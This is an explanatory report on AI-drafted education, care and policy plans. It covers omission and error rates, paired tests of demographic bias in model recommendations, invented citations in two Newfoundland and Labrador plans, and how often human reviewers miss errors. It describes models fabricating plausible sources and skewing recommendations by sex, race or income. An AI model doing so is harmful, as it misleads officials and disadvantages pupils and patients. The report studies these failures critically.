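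A generated draft might well be more individual than a plan assembled from such a menu, but it could also introduce mistakes that are harder to notice. A parent will notice another boy's name pasted into a plan, but may take an invented reading speed for a test result. The studies of goal quality compare how well people and software write, but they don't count false statements in both kinds of plan for the same pupils, which would be the most useful comparison for a school.

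Panorama Education's *AI in Special Education* presents Mesquite, a Texas school district, as an example of AI improving IEP quality and reducing the time spent on documentation. The company is describing its own customer. "Quality" could also mean clearer wording, fewer empty boxes or services that match the child's needs, and only the last would show that the plans had become more accurate.

### EHC plans in England

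English councils and their suppliers have published estimates of time saved and counts of how often officers use drafting tools, but apparently no error rate. Somerset promises that an officer reviews, edits and approves every draft, and Newcastle holds the case worker responsible for the content. These rules establish who should catch mistakes, but not how many the tools make or how many the officers miss.

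The closest evidence comes from other kinds of document, such as hospital discharge summaries, which also combine many professionals' notes. In the San Francisco study, GPT-4 Turbo left out about twice as much as doctors did, though newer models may do better. Omissions are also the main danger in an EHC plan, where a missing sentence can leave a child without therapy for a year.

These plans often include speech therapy. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Pediatric Speech-Language Pathology vignettes* (2025) cites an evaluation in which ratings of AI-written speech and language intervention plans varied considerably, from "Needs Improvement" to "Meets Expectations". The model had to propose the therapy itself. A council tool could get better results because reporting what a therapist has already recommended is easier.

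Councils could measure accuracy without a new experiment if they keep the professional reports, the AI draft and the signed plan. A reviewer would list every service the professionals recommended and check whether each one appears in the draft and in the signed plan. The share missing from the draft is the tool's error rate, and the share missing from the signed plan is the error rate after review. The reviewer would have to decide beforehand whether vague wording, such as "regular access" to therapy, counts as a missing service.

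A sample of 300 signed plans could be enough. If reviewers found every recommended service in them, the council could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its plans were missing one. Even 1% matters at the scale Agilisys reports, because 6,939 uses in under a year would include about 70 plans with a missing service, assuming one plan per use.

A fair audit would include plans that officers wrote without AI. Officers also miss recommendations when they work through a thick file against a 20-week deadline, and a tool that missed fewer would be an improvement even if it still missed many.

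### Lesson plans

Lesson plans should contain fewer invented facts than IEPs because most of their content is general knowledge, which appears often in models' training data. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (Liu, 2025) tested five models on a high-school physics lesson about the electromagnetic spectrum. Each model wrote three plans, and an automatic check found no factual errors in any of the 15.

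The check found omissions, which Liu's "Hallucination Index" counts. A major error adds two points, while a minor error or a missing item adds one. Average scores ranged from 2.00 for Grok 4 to 2.83 for DeepSeek V3.2. Since the plans contained no false statements, all of these points came from omissions, such as a missing value for the speed of light. A reader who saw only the name of the index would conclude that every model had hallucinated. Some of the omissions may have been sensible, because a teacher might leave Planck's constant out of a single lesson for a mixed-ability class.

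Fifteen plans on one standard topic are an easy test. The software checked for equations, constants and key terms, so it could have missed a false claim in ordinary prose. The paper also dates the plans to June 2025 but lists OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released later, among the models, so either the date or the model names must be wrong.

Earlier work was less favourable. Liu cites a 2024 study by Powell and Courchesne, who found factual errors and made-up resources in first-grade science plans from ChatGPT. Invented sources may be harder to fix than factual errors. In *Automatic Large Language Models Creation of Interactive Learning Lessons* (2025), AI-written lessons scored poorly for the authenticity of their references even though the system used retrieval. The retrieved documents made the content more relevant, but the model could still write a reference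 that did not match any of them.

Models make few factual errors in short classroom messages. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British classrooms in which human tutors supervised LearnLM, a Google model for teaching. The tutors flagged factual errors in five of the 3,617 messages it drafted, or about 0.14%, and flagged no harmful content. One of the five had a wrong number in a question about the highest common factor of 6 and 9, which the tutor corrected before sending. Lesson plans are much longer, so they have more room for errors. If a plan contained 100 statements, each with a 0.14% chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, about 13% of such plans would contain at least one error.

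## Does a plan change with the person's sex, race or disability?

A plan can change with the person's sex, race or disability, but how much and in whose favour depends on the model, the decision and how much the prompt says about the person. One 2024 model described older women's care needs more mildly than older men's, while another model given the same records treated women and men alike. Nearly all the evidence comes from invented or altered cases, so it shows that drafts can be skewed, but not whether patients or pupils lost out.

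### How skewed text produces a skewed plan

Some groups are rare in the text that models learn from. TechTarget notes that health datasets often underrepresent patients by class, race, sex or disability. A model with few examples of a group tends to fall back on what is usual for everyone else. Models can misjudge proportions even for a group as large as women. In *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, seven older models wrote synthetic patient records for 20 diseases, and all seven got the balance of men and women significantly wrong for 14 of the diseases.

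Records also preserve unequal treatment as if it were normal. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an emergency-department study in which 45% of women and 56% of men got an opioid, despite similar pain scores. A model that accurately predicted the text of those records would also recommend opioids less often for women. In education, *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes research that traced most of the bias in software for monitoring students' progress to the institutions' own data, particularly on disability, age and gender.

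Stereotypes enter AI models through ordinary writing that nobody meant as hostile. One study in the review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* found that GPT-3.5's recommendation letters used more words about independence and achievement for men than for women. Abandoned medical advice also stays in circulation alongside the advice that replaced it. *Same child, different risk* reports that four major commercial models repeated debunked claims about racial differences.

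Post-training seems to remove some of this bias. GPT-2 and GPT-3, which predate this kind of tuning, recommended different pain treatment depending on a patient's race and sex. Newer models given cases from the same collection mostly don't. They are also larger and were trained on different text, so tuning may not explain the whole improvement.

Tuning may also make a model overcorrect for bias. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026), six recent models, including GPT-5.2, acted as school counsellors. When a prompt vaguely described a pupil as disengaged, the models rated nearly every labelled group higher than "a student" with the same description. Black boys' ratings for gifted programmes were 0.56 points higher on a four-point scale. Tuning is only a guess at the cause. A higher rating doesn't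 always help a pupil, since it could delay support for one who is struggling.

### A paired test, with numbers

In a paired test, researchers give a model two versions of a case that differ only in one personal attribute and compare the outputs. Suppose a teacher wants a behaviour plan for an eight-year-old girl who hits classmates. A tester sends the request with the name Emily, then with the name Lakisha, and records whether each plan removes the girl from class. A single pair of plans could differ by chance, so the tester runs each version 100 times. Thirty of Emily's plans remove her from class, compared with 42 of Lakisha's.

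The difference $d$ is 12 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how far chance would typically move it, is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.30\times0.70}{100}+\frac{0.42\times0.58}{100}}\approx 0.067 .$$

The 95% confidence interval is $d \pm 1.96\times\text{SE}$, or about −1 to 25 points, so chance could still explain the gap. If the tester ran each version 400 times and got the same percentages, the interval would narrow to 5 to 19 points, making chance an unlikely explanation.

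Many researchers instead report a *flip rate*, the share of pairs in which the answer changes. In this example, a plan for Emily and a plan for Lakisha would disagree 47% of the time ($0.30\times0.58+0.70\times0.42$), but two plans for Emily would also disagree 42% of the time ($2\times0.30\times0.70$). This 42% is the *noise floor*, the rate at which answers change when the prompt stays the same.

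Purkayastha and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs*, added short demographic descriptions to 150 medical exam questions, and six models changed 20.3% of their answers. Whether that is a lot depends on the noise floor, which is how often the same models' answers would change anyway. In other research that Young and Matthews cite, noise floors for clinical decisions ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% depending on the model.

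More runs don't fix every problem. Four hundred plans for one girl show only how the model plans for her, so a test also needs many different cases. It needs several names per group too, because a name can have its own associations. In Young and Matthews' pain test, one small model seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's. Nearly all of the gap came from comparisons with one white man's name, Greg Baker, and it almost vanished in comparisons with the other, Todd Walsh. A researcher who makes 20 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level should also expect about one false positive, even if the model is perfectly fair.

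A difference between plans can be justified. Pregnancy rules out some drugs, and a pupil who is new to English may need help with vocabulary. Researchers try to remove such cases beforehand, for instance by leaving out records that mention a mastectomy. A reasonable standard for any remaining difference is whether a specialist could defend it using the person's file or a guideline. For example, a specialist could defend giving a Hispanic pupil shorter texts because her reading test showed she needs them, but not because she is Hispanic.

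### Emergency cases and care records

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes a study that *Nature Medicine* published in April 2025. Researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, including on urgency, tests, treatment and mental-health assessment. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and more often advised no further testing for those with low incomes.

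*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* also reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessment for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental-health assessment for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for other groups. These patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for the number of comparisons.

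These results are hard to attribute to chance, and the finding on scans is hard to justify medically. Homelessness can be a good reason to change a discharge plan, since someone without a fridge can't easily store insulin, but it doesn't change which scan a head injury needs. The models often recommended more care, which can mean unnecessary procedures, so the results don't simply repeat the familiar pattern of Black patients getting less. In its own summary, Mount Sinai wrote that the models "occasionally" altered their decisions. All nine models are at least 20 months old.

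*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested four models on real records, in which London social workers had described older people's needs between 2010 and 2020. Rickman made a male and a female version of each of 617 descriptions and had each model summarize both at six maximum lengths. Two of the models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, were recent at the time, and the other two dated from 2019.

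Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure. Gemma did:

| In Gemma's summaries | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Words about physical health | 15,065 | 14,391 |
| Words about mental health | 3,623 | 3,351 |
| "Unable" | 373 | 276 |
| "Complex" | 167 | 105 |
| "Disabled" | 18 | 1 |

The overall gap in health words is small, about 5% for physical health and 8% for mental health, but it can look much worse in individual pairs of summaries. One man went to hospital after a fall and was treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. In the version about a woman, these became "subsequent health complications". Another man had a "complex medical history", while the matching summary for a woman mentioned that she lived alone in a town house.

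Rickman also checked whether Gemma had invented illnesses for men or left them out for women. A search for 54 medical terms found only 18 invented diagnoses across all four models' summaries, so the differences came mainly from omission. A manager who checked the woman's summary against her file would find nothing false in it, but might still think her needs less urgent than the man's.

Nobody made care decisions from these summaries, so the study can't show that women would have received fewer hours of help. Gemma had 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 had 8 billion, far fewer than the best current models. Llama 3 had also cleaned up the texts and swapped the sexes in them, which might have helped it summarize them consistently.

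*Sex and gender in digital mental health* attributes the contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 to training choices rather than an unavoidable feature of the technology, which seems right. But it also reports that Gemma recast women's physical problems as emotional sensitivity and anxiety, and Rickman did not find this. The word "emotional" was more common for women in summaries by BART, one of the 2019 models, and Gemma used more mental-health terms for men.

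### What the 2026 tests found

The review of medical models covered 16 studies of gender bias, and researchers found bias in 15 of them. That count gives little indication of how large the bias was, and journals may be less likely to publish studies that find none. Two large tests from 2026, both by the same pair of researchers, led to different conclusions.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, had five models decide how urgently emergency patients needed care. They swapped the sex and first name in 9,346 cases based on real hospital data. They also ran a test with name, age and sex removed, which left the two versions of each case practically identical. How often the decision differed between versions in that test is therefore a rough estimate of the models' random variation, though the missing age may also have made them less certain.

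| Model | Flip rate, sex and name swapped | Flip rate, name, age and sex hidden | Times the woman was rated less urgent for each time the man was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Young and Matthews decided in advance to treat any flip rate above 5% as more than random variation, and all five models exceeded that threshold. The third column makes that interpretation unconvincing for some of them. Nemotron had by far the highest flip rate, but it seems mostly erratic. DeepSeek's flip rate barely fell when the model was no longer told who was a woman.

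The last column is better evidence, because random flips should favour men and women equally often. DeepSeek's flips went against women more than twice as often as against men, and by 91 to 10 in chest pain cases. Across all cases, the woman fared worse in about 8% of pairs and the man in about 4%, a net disadvantage for women of roughly 4 percentage points. For Gemini, it was under 2 points. Neither figure means that the woman's rating was the wrong one, since both ratings in a pair could be too urgent or not urgent enough.

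The pain test, from November 2026, is the most thorough null result. Young and Matthews ran 17 models, some of them with several settings, on six cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician. They varied the patient's race (four groups) and sex (two), using an explicit label in some versions and only a name in others. The name-only versions tested whether tuning makes a model careful only when the prompt contains the word "Black". Of 1,386 comparisons with a white man, none was statistically significant after correction across the whole study, and names revealed no bias that labels had hidden. In the 50 clinician-written cases, every group's average pain rating was within 0.17 points out of 10 of the white man's. Six differences were significant under a weaker correction that covered only a single model's comparisons, and all six favoured Black patients.

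A hospital's choice of model mattered far more than the patient's characteristics. Depending on the model, between 6% and 93% of answers gave the same white man the higher opioid dose.

The pain test conflicts with the triage test less than it seems to. Its results for opioids were less precise than those for pain ratings, and differences of up to about 16 percentage points remained possible for some models and groups. The test could easily have missed a net disadvantage of 4 points, like DeepSeek's in triage. Nine of the 17 model settings tested on the clinician-written cases also offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room for anyone else to be offered one more often. Both tests mainly used small or cheap models, not the strongest ones, and asked for a single decision instead of a full plan.

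Young and Matthews describe two other recent studies that did not find an effect of race. One varied only names in hiring, lending and medical triage, and found no reliable difference in any of 36 planned comparisons. In the other, also on triage, models changed patients' priority in harmful ways because of homelessness, drug use or a psychiatric history, but not because of race, language or insurance. Developers may have worked harder to reduce bias about race than about these other labels, but nobody has shown that this explains the results.

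### Behaviour plans and feedback for pupils

In August 2025, the nonprofit Common Sense Media published a test of behaviour plans from MagicSchool and Google's Gemini. According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025), the testers described an aggressive pupil who struggled with reading. They ran the same prompt 50 times with names associated with white pupils and 50 times with names associated with Black pupils, split evenly between boys' and girls' names. They concluded that the plans for Black pupils were more punitive.

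Gemini's plan for Annie called for "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression, while its plan for Lakeesha called for "immediate" ones. Kareem's plan didn't mention how to respond to aggression. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Prothero (2025), in *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?*, that the individual plans for Black pupils had looked "pretty good" and that the pattern emerged only from the whole sample. If so, a teacher who reads every plan carefully still won't find the bias, because she never sees the plan the same child would have got under another name.

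Google and MagicSchool both said they could not replicate the findings, though Google turned off its shortcut for behaviour plans while it investigated. The published examples can't settle the dispute because MagicSchool gave the Georgetown students a different plan every time they repeated a prompt. With 50 plans per group, the frequency of a feature found in about half the plans would have to differ between groups by roughly 20 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The coverage doesn't include counts of how often features appeared in each group's plans. The test is a good reason to run a larger one, but it is weak evidence of how biased either product is.

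A single pair of prompts is even weaker evidence. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, ChatGPT gave a third-grader's story 1 point out of 2 when the child was described in the prompt as white and 0 when described as Black. The model might also have given different scores to two identical prompts.

Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) collected much more data at Stanford for *Marked Pedagogies*. They had four older models comment on the same 600 eighth-grade essays with different descriptions of the writer. The comments contained more praise and less criticism when the writer was described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female or learning-disabled. Comments for Hispanic pupils and English learners focused on grammar and formal English, while those for white pupils focused on evidence and argument.

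Tan and colleagues measured the shift by listing the 20 words most typical of each kind of feedback and counting how often they appeared. These words' share of the text rose from 4.9% to 8.7% for English learners and from 3.3% to 6.6% for pupils with a learning disability. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because the researchers chose the words for being unusually common in the same feedback, but the examples still show a clear shift in emphasis. The effects were smaller and less consistent with names instead of labels.

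A special-education plan is meant to adapt to a pupil's disability, but the term "learning disability" doesn't specify what the pupil finds hard. A boy with a disability in mathematics may write very well, and simpler comments on his essay would hold him back. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) reports a similar pattern in science and mathematics teaching in India and the United States. Four models gave simpler explanations to disadvantaged students, and disability, income and the language of schooling made the largest difference.

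In the counselling test by Adamczyk and colleagues, labels mattered most when the prompt gave few concrete facts about the pupil. The test covered race, sex, income and immigration, and produced 243,000 answers. When the prompt contained almost nothing but the label, the models rated the prospects of low-income pupils 0.59 points below those of "a student" on the four-point scale, and those of affluent pupils 0.39 points above. The average bias across all groups was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and fell to 0.07 with concrete facts such as grades and attendance.

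When a prompt gives little detail, the model fills the gap with whatever usually goes with the label, much as it filled in the missing ramipril dose. Tests that use such prompts, including the ones in Georgetown, may therefore overstate the bias in plans that teachers write from full assessments. The tests are closer to what happens when a teacher in a hurry types two lines about a pupil.

### Are people any fairer?

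Doctors and teachers are biased too, as defenders of these tools point out. In a study that Young and Matthews cite, half of the white medical students and junior doctors surveyed believed myths about how Black and white bodies differ, and those who did judged a Black patient's pain to be milder. A model that rates pain equally could improve on the care that patients get now. Research has also found that teachers, especially white ones, overpraise minority pupils and avoid criticizing their work, and Tan and colleagues saw much the same in the models.

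To compare bias in models and people, researchers would need to give both the same cases, and most of the tests here didn't. Models also don't always show the human pattern of bias. In heart-attack care, the gap in death rates between women and men is widest among the young. In Young and Matthews' triage test, Gemini's bias against women appeared only from the age of 45 and was greatest after 65, so a hospital that checked for the human pattern could miss it.

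A drafting tool that 25 councils use can apply the same bias in all of them, whereas a biased officer affects only her own caseload. But the tool is easier to test, because a supplier can run the same 9,346 patients through it twice before selling it. A nurse asked to assess that many patients twice would notice the repetition.

### Hiding the attribute

Hiding a patient's sex is an obvious way to stop a model from treating women differently, and it worked well for Gemini in the triage test. Removing name, age and sex cut its flip rate from 11.7% to 0.5%, while its agreement with the hospital's own triage fell only slightly, from 0.598 to 0.584 on a scale where 1 is perfect. DeepSeek's bias against women also disappeared, but its agreement fell from 0.535 to 0.446, and Nemotron's fell by more than half. Both models had lost the patient's age, which matters in an emergency because chest pain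 calls for a different plan at 25 than at 75.

Removing only the name would help with some models but not others. When Young and Matthews changed the sex but kept the name, Gemini no longer favoured either sex, while DeepSeek still rated women as less urgent more often than men. Instructing the models to ignore demographics brought Gemini closer to even treatment but barely changed DeepSeek's results. With that instruction, the flip rate nearly tripled for Mistral and nearly quadrupled for GPT-4.1 Nano.

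The model can also infer a person's sex, race or disability when the prompt leaves it out, for example from a drug that mostly women take or from the way a pupil writes. The Hechinger Report notes that teachers seldom type in a pupil's race, but school databases often hold such details, and AI tools built into them may have access to more than a teacher would choose to share.

For most plans, it makes sense to remove the person's name and race and keep whatever affects their needs. MagicSchool tells teachers to leave names out. A care plan may still need to record that a woman speaks only Bengali or eats halal food, although both facts hint at her background. An EHC plan can't conceal a child's disability, because the disability is the reason for the plan, so describing the child in detail is better protection. A therapist's finding that he follows two-step instructions but not three-step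 ones gives the model something specific to him, whereas the word "autistic" alone may lead it to describe a typical autistic child.

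## How did invented sources get into plans for whole health and school systems?

A plan for a whole health or school system cites published research. Nobody can check it against a person's file, because it doesn't describe any one patient or pupil. In 2025, journalists found that two ten-year plans in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, one for schools and one for the health workforce, cited works that do not exist.

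### The Education Accord

Newfoundland and Labrador published its Education Accord on 28 August 2025. The government's *Education Accord NL Available to the Public* (2025) describes it as a ten-year vision with 110 "calls to transformation". Anne Burke and Karen Goodnough, education professors at Memorial University, led the work for 18 months. According to DigiconAsia, it drew on 9,000 surveys and input from 400 educators. The province spent about 755,000 Canadian dollars on it.

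Within about two weeks, Radio-Canada reported that at least 15 of the Accord's 400 or more citations were to works that did not exist. One was to *Schoolyard Games*, supposedly a National Film Board film, which matches a made-up example in a university style guide. A language model could have learned the entry from the guide and repeated it as a real source. But a person who copied the guide's layout could also have forgotten to delete the example, so this citation alone doesn't prove that anyone used AI.

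Bernard Davis, the education minister at the time, called it "preposterous" to think that someone had asked AI for an Education Accord, according to *PCs 'not prioritizing' review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal* in The Independent, a news site in the province. Someone could still have used AI just to find or tidy up references. In November, after a change of government, the education department described the false citations as "generated by AI" and called them unacceptable.

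Who introduced the invented sources is still in dispute. The radio station VOCM reported that Burke and Goodnough first said the errors occurred during final editing and formatting. They later told CBC they could "only assume that it happened with government". The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* treats the department's November statement as a hint that their assumption was right, because it promised strict review of "any application of AI within government".

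That hint is weak evidence because it was probably a stock reply. According to CTV News, the Premier's Office had used the same wording a few days earlier about the health plan, which an outside firm wrote. Comparing the professors' submitted draft with the published version would be a much better test. Tony Wakeham, now the premier, promised during his campaign to publish the Accord in full without government edits, which would let anyone make that comparison.

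### The health workforce plan

The other document is the 526-page Health Human Resources Plan, for which the province paid the consulting firm Deloitte about 1.6 million dollars. In May 2025, the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Provincial Government Releases Health Human Resources Plan* announced ten-year forecasts for 21 health occupations and more than 100 recommendations. In November, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* revealed that the plan contained at least four false citations, on local recruitment, financial incentives, virtual care and the effects of the pandemic on staff.

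Deloitte had credited Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing researcher at Dalhousie University, with co-writing a paper on the cost-effectiveness of local recruitment. She told The Independent that the paper "does not exist" and that she had worked with only three of the six other people named. Deloitte also credited Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor, with co-writing a study of what it costs to retain rural nurses. Her team had studied rural nursing but had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis or had the financial data for one.

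The link in the citation about the pandemic opened an unrelated article on a real journal's website. The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report* adds that the journal's owner confirmed it had never published the cited paper.

Deloitte denied using AI to write the plan but admitted it had "selectively" used AI to support "a small number of research citations". A month earlier, its Australian firm had agreed to refund part of the fee for a welfare report that contained nonexistent papers and a fabricated quotation from a court judgment (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*).

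The false titles suggest how the errors may have arisen. Deloitte wrote that respiratory therapists had reported more work and stress because of the pandemic. The paper it cited, "The impact of COVID-19 on respiratory therapist workload and stress levels in Canada", has a title that nearly repeats the claim. If a writer gives a model a finished claim and asks for a source, a model that has none tends to produce a plausible one, with a paraphrase of the claim as the title and well-known researchers in the field as the authors. This is a guess about Deloitte's workflow, but it fits the firm's description of using AI to "support" citations. If it is right, the claims were written before anyone looked for evidence.

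In the same plan, Deloitte recommended generative AI to help develop "personalized treatment plans" for patients.

| | Education Accord | Health Human Resources Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Established | At least 15 cited works do not exist | At least four citations are false |
| Admitted | The co-chairs and the minister accepted that there were errors, and the next government attributed them to AI | Deloitte used AI for some citations |
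| Disputed | Whether the errors arose before or after the professors submitted their draft | How much the recommendations depended on the false sources |

### What the government did next

The government took the Accord off its website and hired Brack and Brine, a research and editing firm in Labrador, to review every reference. In October 2025 the education department expected to finish the corrected version within weeks, but by late November it was promising it for the new year. For the health plan, the government asked Deloitte to check its own citations.

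Before the second scandal, Wakeham's office told The Independent that it was "not prioritizing" a review of its AI policies. The province added AI provisions to its contract templates on 2 December 2025, days after the report about Deloitte, and changed its bidding forms on 15 January 2026, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. Bidders must now declare all intended or potential uses of AI, and the province can refuse or audit any of them. Deloitte's 2023 contract had no terms on AI, as The Canadian Press' *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026) reports.

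Under the new procurement rules, Deloitte would have had to disclose that it planned to use AI for citations, but an official would still have had to look the citations up. The rules also cover only outside suppliers, so they wouldn't have prevented the Accord's errors if those arose inside the government.

Efforts to hold Deloitte to account have achieved little. In March 2026 the health department was still "reviewing options related to compensation". The province's accounting regulator opened an investigation after a complaint from a resident, Chris Bruce, but dropped it in May. Brake (2026) explains in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* that the contract was with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company that the regulator does not register. It does register the accounting firm Deloitte LLP, but that firm had no part in the plan.

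Brake also obtained emails in which government staff listed Deloitte among those who had approved a draft reply to The Independent's questions about the errors. The department says it consulted the firm only to confirm the timeline of the review. The health minister rejected the draft and wrote her own reply.

The province kept working with Deloitte. In June 2025, before the scandal, it had chosen the firm to review how many nurses the health system needs. The nurses' union met with the government and Deloitte about that review in October 2026, according to VOCM's *Update on Core Staffing Review to be Provided to RNU Membership* (2026). The province released the review later that month.

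### Were the recommendations unaffected?

Davis and Deloitte both insisted that the false citations had not affected the recommendations. Deloitte said so while it was still revising the plan. A reader can test this defence by removing a false source and checking what still supports the claim it was cited for.

Deloitte cited the paper attributed to Tomblin Murphy for the claim that local recruitment is "typically the most cost-effective strategy". Its reasons were that hiring locally avoids relocation packages, makes staff less likely to leave and can reduce recruitment and training costs. The point about relocation is true almost by definition, and the one about retention is plausible, since people with family nearby have more reason to stay. The point about recruitment and training costs is doubtful, because the province may have to pay to train a local nurse, while a nurse from abroad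 arrives already trained.

Even if all three reasons were true, they wouldn't show which strategy costs less overall. Suppose it costs $40,000 to recruit and relocate a nurse from overseas who stays for four years, or $10,000 per year of service. Suppose a local nurse costs $70,000, mostly for an extra training place. Local recruitment is cheaper if she stays for ten years, at $7,000 per year, but more expensive if she stays for five, at $14,000 per year. These figures are invented, but a cost-effectiveness study would need real figures of this kind, and without the paper Deloitte's claim is a reasonable guess.

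Recruiting locally is still a sensible recommendation for a province short of nurses. But the government's announcement listed both local and international recruitment campaigns, and a false statement about which is cheaper could affect how money is divided between them. There is no public evidence that it did. When the government published the plan, it said that work on many of the recommendations was already under way, so at least some of those decisions can't have depended on the false citations.

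Deloitte cited the nonexistent study by MacLeod's team for the claim that financial incentives have "inherent cost savings benefits" because replacing staff costs more. The savings aren't inherent, since a bonus also goes to people who would have stayed without it. If a hospital pays 100 nurses $5,000 each and replacing one costs $50,000, the bonuses must prevent ten departures to break even. The paper about respiratory therapists matters less, because few people would doubt that the pandemic made their work harder.

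In a narrower defence, the health department told Brake that the plan's long-term value lies in its model for forecasting staff numbers, which the false citations did not affect. This is probably right, since such a forecast depends mainly on data about staff and patients. But a forecast that the province will be short of nurses doesn't show whether bonuses, local training or overseas recruitment would fill the gap most cheaply, and Deloitte used the false citations to support claims about those choices.

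Burke and Goodnough said that the Accord's 110 calls came from ideas suggested by people in the province. If so, most of the calls may not have depended on the false sources. But consultation shows what teachers and parents want, not whether a measure will work. James LeBlanc, a physicist at Memorial University who checked some of the references, found that some "key fundamental statements" rested on a single fake reference.

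Wakeham promised to check the assumptions behind each of the Accord's recommendations. That is much better than just deleting the false references, which would leave the same claims with no evidence. It would also avoid dismissing sound recommendations because of the false references. Paul Walsh, who runs the province's autism society, had criticized an interim version for neglecting pupils with disabilities. He was pleased with the final one and hoped the scandal wouldn't distract from its "very solid core message".

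### Checking whether a source exists, and whether it supports the claim

Anyone can check whether most sources exist by searching for their titles, without knowing anything about schools or nursing. At two minutes each, the roughly 450 citations that Davis attributed to the Accord would take 15 hours. Even a partial check would have had a good chance of revealing the problem. If 15 of 450 citations are false, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of $n$ is

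$$1-\binom{435}{n}\Big/\binom{450}{n},$$

which is about 50% for 20 citations and 89% for 60.

A few citations take longer to check. A search that finds nothing doesn't quite prove that a source was invented, because databases miss some obscure reports. The Independent therefore asked the people credited with the missing papers whether they had written them.

Software that only tests whether links work is not enough, because it would have passed the link in Deloitte's plan that led to the wrong article. It can also raise false alarms, as in a recent dispute at Memorial University. *MUN Provost Jennifer Lokash published report with incorrect citations* (Barter, 2026) summarizes an anonymous review of the university's restructuring report. The working group behind the report had used AI to organize material and extract themes, and said its members had verified the analysis and recommendations.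 The reviewer counted 218 citations in one appendix and found only 18 that linked to the document they named. About one in five links ended in a tag that suggests someone had copied them from ChatGPT.

These counts come from one unnamed critic, and a citation with a missing or broken link can still refer to a real work. In one of Barter's examples, the link to a paper on university mergers is dead, but the paper exists at another address. In another, the link for a chapter on merging Finnish university libraries opens a chapter about mobile services instead. A checker has to compare the title on the linked page with the title in the citation, which software can do easily.

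Checking whether a real source supports the claim takes far more work. Someone has to obtain the full text, find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports what the plan says. Suppose Deloitte had cited a real study which found that nurses from rural areas stay longer in rural jobs. The study would support the claim about turnover but not the claim about cost, and a reader would need to understand the difference. At half an hour per citation, checking 450 would take 225 hours, or six working weeks, and people who know the field would have to do much of the work.

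The false citations that journalists found were therefore the easiest kind to catch. A model can also cite a real paper for a claim that the paper doesn't support, and searching for the title won't reveal the error. An editor can create the same problem by replacing a nonexistent paper with a real one on the same topic without reconsidering the claim.

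## What catches errors before a plan is used?

Almost every policy on generated plans relies on a person to read the draft before anyone acts on it. How well this works depends on how many errors that person catches. If 10% of drafts contain a serious error and reviewers catch 60% of those drafts, 400 of every 10,000 plans go out with a serious error. If reviewers catch only 30%, the number rises to 700.

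A more accurate model may not reduce the number of bad plans that get past reviewers. Suppose a new model halves the error rate to 5%, but reviewers start to skim because they seldom find errors, and they catch only 20% of the bad drafts. Out of 10,000 plans, 400 would still be bad after review. Wu and colleagues worry about this in medicine, because an incomplete answer from a system people trust looks just like a complete one. Accepting a machine's suggestion without enough checking is called *automation bias*, which researchers first described in aviation.

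### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Researchers can measure a reviewer's catch rate by planting errors, because they then know how many there were to find. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients and had primary-care doctors edit the drafts. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). They caught omissions and false statements at about the same rate. If 10% of plans contained a serious error and reviewers did no better than these doctors, roughly 700 in 10,000 plans would still contain a serious error after review.

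Review can work much better. *For the record* cites a study in which review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense, so an editor can spot it without hearing the recording. A language model's mistakes usually read smoothly, which could partly explain the difference.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

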